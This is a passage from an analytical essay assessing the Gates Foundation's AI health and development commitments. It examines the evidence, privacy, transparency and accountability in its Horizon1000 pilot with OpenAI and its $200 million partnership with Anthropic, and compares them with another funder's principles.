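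Neither gives the split or says how much is cash. Particle.news' *Gates Foundation and OpenAI Launch $50 Million Horizon1000* says that OpenAI will supply technology and expertise while the foundation coordinates the work with African governments. If so, much of OpenAI's share may be access to its own models. A company can value that access at the price it charges customers or at the much lower cost of running the computers, so the $50 million figure could be inflated. Divided among 1,000 clinics, $50 million is $50,000 each for the whole period, and clinics cannot use any part provided as software to pay for electricity or salaries.

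OpenAI calls Horizon1000 a pilot, and Particle.news reports that Rwanda would start with a little over 50 clinics. A start of that size is consistent with the 2023 principles. But the partners announced the target of 1,000 clinics at the same time, and neither Gates nor OpenAI cited a trial of the tools to support it. To meet the target, they would have to multiply the number of clinics by nearly 20 in about two years, a pace they set before anyone could know the results from the first clinics.

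In *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*, a comment on a health information forum, NPW objected that Horizon1000 seemed to offer many solutions at once and said researchers should rigorously evaluate each one. NPW was also asking the partners to fund the forum's own plan, but the criticism is sound. Transcribing a consultation and advising on a diagnosis carry very different risks. If a clinic adopted tools for both at the same time and its patients did better, nobody could tell which tool had helped or whether the other had done harm.

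Gates could reply that delay also causes deaths, because patients go without a tool that works while they wait for a trial. This is a serious argument where the alternative is often no doctor at all. However, the partners can't equip 1,000 clinics at once, so most clinics will have to wait anyway. If the partners drew lots to decide which clinics went first, the clinics still waiting would serve as a comparison group, and researchers could run a randomised trial without slowing the programme down. EVAH's first call appears to cover the kind of tools in Horizon1000, although the EVAH announcement does not mention the programme.

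HLTH's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026) named Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria as the next countries in January, and in September Suzman told Pollard that the pilot would soon include other African countries. If those countries begin before the Rwandan clinics have reported patient outcomes, the foundation will be gathering evidence while it expands, which is the weaker reading of what Suzman promised.

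## Privacy, transparency and accountability

Researchers need patient records to find out whether an AI tool helps patients, and those records may include private information. In the 2023 principles, Suzman covers personal information under "Address privacy and security" and what outsiders can see under "Ensure transparency".

### The commitments

Suzman calls for regular privacy and security assessments and for compliance with data protection law. Anyone who collects sensitive data should first get people's informed consent, which means they understand what will happen to their information and freely agree to it. People should also be able to opt out and should receive materials in a suitable local language. These standards are hard to meet in a clinic. A woman in labour who has walked two hours to see the only midwife will probably agree to whatever the midwife asks, and a form in Chichewa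 will not help her if she cannot read.

Suzman discusses transparency in light of the possibility that companies will commercialise AI tools. He says that all the foundation's grants are on the public record and that a conflict-of-interest policy guides all its work. He also wants data shared "to the greatest extent possible as a public good", so that others can keep testing and improving the tools.

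Anyone can check the claim about grants by searching the foundation's database. The privacy commitments are much harder to check because Suzman does not promise to publish any assessment or consent form, or even the number of assessments carried out.

### Sharing data without exposing patients

Your Choice, the Johannesburg chatbot that asks people about their sexual history, shows how the two sets of commitments can conflict. Researchers elsewhere might want its conversations to test whether it underestimates the risk of HIV for Zulu speakers, which is the kind of testing Suzman has in mind. But if a woman mentioned her age, her street and her husband's job, people who know her might recognise her even without her name. The team could delete those details, but researchers may need some of them to detect bias. Opting out would also do little to protect a user's privacy once strangers had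 copied the conversations.

Suzman does not say which commitment takes precedence. "To the greatest extent possible" implies some limit, and he presumably doesn't want grantees to publish anything that the law forbids. Privacy would therefore take precedence in countries that enforce strong data protection laws. Elsewhere, grantees would have to weigh the two commitments. Suzman could have resolved this by telling them to share data only as widely as patients' consent allows.

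A team could share some of the benefit without sharing the records by publishing invented test cases based on real ones, or by letting approved researchers analyse the conversations on a secure computer without taking copies. Both cost money, and a team funded by one of the 2023 grants would struggle to keep a secure service running.

In *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* (September 2026), the Gates Foundation and its partners in the language coalition say that data should be gathered "responsibly and with consent" and that non-proprietary data should be open to every builder. The exception for proprietary data depends on who owns the data, not on how sensitive it is. A recording of a patient describing her symptoms in Wolof may belong to no company and still be private. She may also have agreed to help a clinic in Dakar but not every AI company, so her consent would have to cover open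 release.

The Gates Foundation takes a similar view of what applicants send it. In the rules for a 2026 round of grants of up to $150,000, it describes information from its grantmaking as a public good. This appears to be subject to its privacy notice. Applicants therefore have reason to think carefully before including unpublished patient data in a proposal.

### Seeing a problem and getting it fixed

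Suzman mentions transparency and accountability together, but an organisation can have one without the other. It is transparent if outsiders can see what it is doing, and accountable if someone can demand an explanation or a correction and it has to respond.

Suppose the company behind the Malawian midwives' adviser left recordings of their questions on an unprotected server. A public grant record would show who paid the company and how much, but to get the recordings deleted, the midwives would need help from somebody with power over the company, such as a regulator, a court or a funder that could withhold the next payment. Conversely, a government auditor might force the company to secure the server without the public hearing about it.

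The legal challenge to Kenya's recent health agreement with the United States is an example of accountability. *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid* (George, 2026) describes a five-year framework worth about $2.5 billion, under which Kenya would share aggregated health data and give the United States access to its health information systems. Opponents challenged the framework in court, including its provisions on data. On 9 October 2026 the Court of Appeal let the government go ahead for the time being, with a further hearing set for 30 October. The opponents knew enough of the terms to object to them, and they could ask a court to stop the agreement. The foundation is not a party to this agreement, but someone who objected to one of its own partnerships would also first have to learn the terms.

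### The advisory committee

Suzman gave the committee of outside experts on ethics and equity four jobs: sharing insights on programme design, advising on ethical practice and on how to guard against bias and unintended consequences, and providing accountability within the foundation and among its grantees. The first three are forms of advice, but accountability requires more, because a committee that can only advise has no remedy if the foundation ignores it. Suzman did not say whether the committee could see grant agreements, publish its objections or halt a project.

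Devex reported that the foundation was still setting up the panel in about June 2023. By August, Juliana Rotich, the Kenyan technology entrepreneur, had agreed to serve on the "AI Ethics and Safety Advisory committee", according to the Ugandan site HEJNU. Suzman had called it an "ethics and equity" committee. The foundation may have changed the committee's remit or just used the name loosely.

No list of the committee's other members has come to light, nor have any minutes, reports or recommendations. The foundation's *AI for Equity* page did not mention the committee in November 2026, although it listed grants and partnerships going back to 2023. The committee may still meet in private and give useful advice, or it may have stopped meeting years ago. Outsiders cannot tell which, so the committee currently provides no accountability to the public. The foundation could improve accountability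 at little expense by publishing the members' names and a yearly note of what they advised and how it responded.

### One grant in the database

In August 2026 the foundation awarded a six-month grant of $114,000 to Partnership on AI, a San Francisco non-profit that brings technology companies together with academics and charities (Gates Foundation, 2026). The grant pays for "stakeholder engagement" to inform a global index of how widely people adopt and use generative AI. The foundation's database lists the grant's topic as data infrastructure, the region served as global and the division responsible as the U.S. Program.

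A journalist could use this information to add up the foundation's payments to one organisation, or to ask why its American division is paying for work on a global index. But the entry is of little use for checking compliance with most of the 2023 principles.

| Commitment | What an outsider can learn from the entry |
|---|---|
| Public record of grants | The recipient, amount, month, duration and purpose |
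| Co-design | The grant pays for consultation, but the entry does not identify the people or countries involved |
| Privacy | Nothing about whether the work involves personal data |
| Data as a public good | Nothing about whether the index and its data will be free to use |
| Conflicts of interest | Nothing about whether anyone checked for them |
| Expansion as evidence accumulates | Nothing about what the grantee must show before receiving more money |

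The line on conflicts of interest matters here because Microsoft was among the companies that founded Partnership on AI in 2016, and a global index of AI use could influence where governments and investors put their money. This does not make the grant improper, since an index needs advice from people who know the industry, and the non-profit's members include many critics of the large companies.

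A long privacy report would be an unreasonable demand for six months of meetings. Two extra fields would answer most of the questions, one for whether a project collects personal data and one for links to whatever it produces. These fields would matter far more for a grant that put an AI tool in hundreds of clinics.

### The Anthropic partnership

A database of grants is less suited to recording an agreement in which a company contributes its own product. On 14 May 2026, the foundation and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a $200 million partnership over four years. Officials told Dastin of Reuters that Anthropic's half would consist of usage credits for Claude and support from its technical staff. The foundation is contributing grants, programme design and expertise. However, The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million* began by attributing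 the whole sum to Anthropic.

Each of the foundation's grants should appear in its database. Suzman's promise of a public record doesn't cover Anthropic's credits and staff time, valued at about $100 million. The cash value of the credits is uncertain, as is that of OpenAI's contribution to Horizon1000.

The largest part of the work concerns health in low- and middle-income countries. According to Anthropic, scientists will use Claude to screen possible vaccines and drugs, starting with polio, HPV and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder. Claude will also make the foundation's disease forecasts easier for non-specialists to use. Health ministries will get help using data to place staff, manage supplies and detect outbreaks. Other programmes cover tutoring in the United States, apps for basic reading and arithmetic in sub-Saharan Africa and India, and advice for small farmers.

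The partners have been fairly specific about what they will release:

- For education, Anthropic promises benchmarks (standard tests of how well a model performs), datasets and knowledge graphs, which map how facts or skills relate, for instance that a pupil needs fractions before ratios. It said it would release the first of these by the end of 2026.
- For farming, it promises datasets on local crops and further benchmarks.
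- For African languages, Janet Zhou, a director at the foundation, told Dastin that the partners want to support the collection and labelling of data for public release.

Zhou said the emphasis on public goods came partly from governments' fears about "proprietary lock-in and sovereignty". The promised releases address some of those fears, since a ministry could use a public benchmark to compare Claude with a competitor and choose the competitor. The Next Web considers the releases perhaps the most significant part of the deal, provided they are "genuinely open". But Anthropic also lists its farming improvements to Claude among the tools it will release as public goods, and it is hard to see how it could release them while keeping the model closed.

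The announcement contains no data or privacy terms. This omission matters a great deal for the ministries' health data, for children who use the tutoring tools, and for Americans whose skills and qualifications will go into portable digital records. It hardly matters for vaccine screening and crop datasets, which need little or no personal information. Anthropic also plans "connectors" that give Claude direct access to other platforms. If Malawi's health ministry connected its patient register to Claude, it would need to know whether Anthropic could keep the data or train on it, where the data would be stored, and what would happen to it after the four years. Anthropic's ordinary customer terms may cover some of this, and the partners may have signed stricter ones.

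*Gates Foundation expands AI partnerships across health, education, and development*, from the trade publication GRIP, asks whether privacy will be a key concern in these deals. The partners have given the public no way to answer that question. The foundation has called for countries and communities to control their data, and it could act on that call by publishing any data terms it agreed with Anthropic.

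George's warning about "tied aid", which recipients must spend on the donor's suppliers, also applies to Claude credits. A school programme can spend them only on Claude, which deepens its dependence on one supplier. Vota (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Is Digital Dependency Disguised as Funding*, points out that Anthropic's filings to sell shares to the public don't oblige anyone to spend a dollar in a low-income country. The foundation may have a contract that binds Anthropic to its half of the $200 million, but a health ministry that is not a party to it probably could not enforce it.

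### Gates's ties to the industry

Suzman presents commercial interest as something that companies bring to the foundation's work, but critics can point to an interest at the top of the foundation too. Gates, its chair, made his fortune at Microsoft, which has invested heavily in OpenAI, and the foundation works with both companies. According to Pollard, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and Google's charitable arm also helped launch a funding call for African languages.

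In his August essay, published in English as *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026), Gates himself acknowledged a "potential bias" because he still has financial ties to the technology industry, Pollard reports. He says his views "are not motivated by the potential to make money for myself", as quoted in AV Club's *Bill Gates has concerns about all this AI stuff* (2026). His 2025 promise to give 99% of his remaining wealth to the foundation is some evidence for this.

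The reply is credible as a statement about his motives, since a man who is giving away nearly everything has little personal use for a higher share price. But the pledge only transfers the financial interest to the foundation, which will eventually receive more if his technology holdings rise in value. Gates is also trustee of the endowment, and keeping the foundation's staff out of investment decisions does not separate his two roles. Apart from money, his background could also bias him, because someone who spent decades building software may sincerely overestimate what it can do for a clinic without enough nurses.

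Joanna Bryson, a scholar of AI ethics, replied to the essay in hasty notes titled *Gates joke here, maybe "Bryson at the Gates of Dawning AI"* (2026). She thinks Gates's assurance that AI's errors will be fixed suits people who want to prop up the valuations of generative AI companies. She also expects anyone who cares about inequality to mention redistribution at some point. However, she agrees with him about cybercrime, autonomous weapons and the risks to children. Her remark about valuations identifies who benefits from his optimism, but it is not evidence that the optimism is wrong, because that depends on results from clinics and schools.

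The foundation's one good defence is that it works with several competing companies, which makes it less likely that Gates is steering business to a favourite. That doesn't address the larger worry that the foundation will choose AI when money for salaries or medicines would do more good. To address it, the foundation would have to explain how it compared the options and whether Gates took part in the decision. Suzman says only that the foundation has a conflict-of-interest policy and follows it.

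### Another funder's principles

Few foundations have AI grants that anyone could check. In *Building a Just AI Future*, Scott (2025) cites a survey in which only 10% of foundations said they supported grantees in using AI. Scott runs the Kapor Foundation, an American funder concerned with equity in technology. The foundation has published five principles for responsible AI, which say that funders should ask whether AI is the right solution, audit its effects regularly, support projects that shift power, improve public understanding of AI, and build shared ways to hold developers accountable.

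Some of Scott's recommendations are easier to check than Suzman's. Scott says that funders must support journalists, researchers and activists who document the harms of AI, as well as groups that campaign for rules. Anyone with a list of a foundation's grants could see whether it had done so. Scott's call for regular audits is no easier to check than Suzman's call for regular assessments, because Scott does not say who should carry them out or whether they should publish the results. Scott also does not promise, as Suzman does, that every grant is on the public record.

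The two funders differ most on accountability. Suzman proposed a committee that the foundation would appoint, while Scott would pay outsiders to look for problems and make them public. Outsiders who depend on a foundation's money may hesitate to criticise it, but they can still publish what they find about other organisations. The Gates Foundation could easily afford to fund such work too. One per cent of its $1 billion pledge would pay for nearly 90 grants the size of the one to Partnership on AI, and some could go to reporters and patients' groups in the countries where it is introducing these tools.
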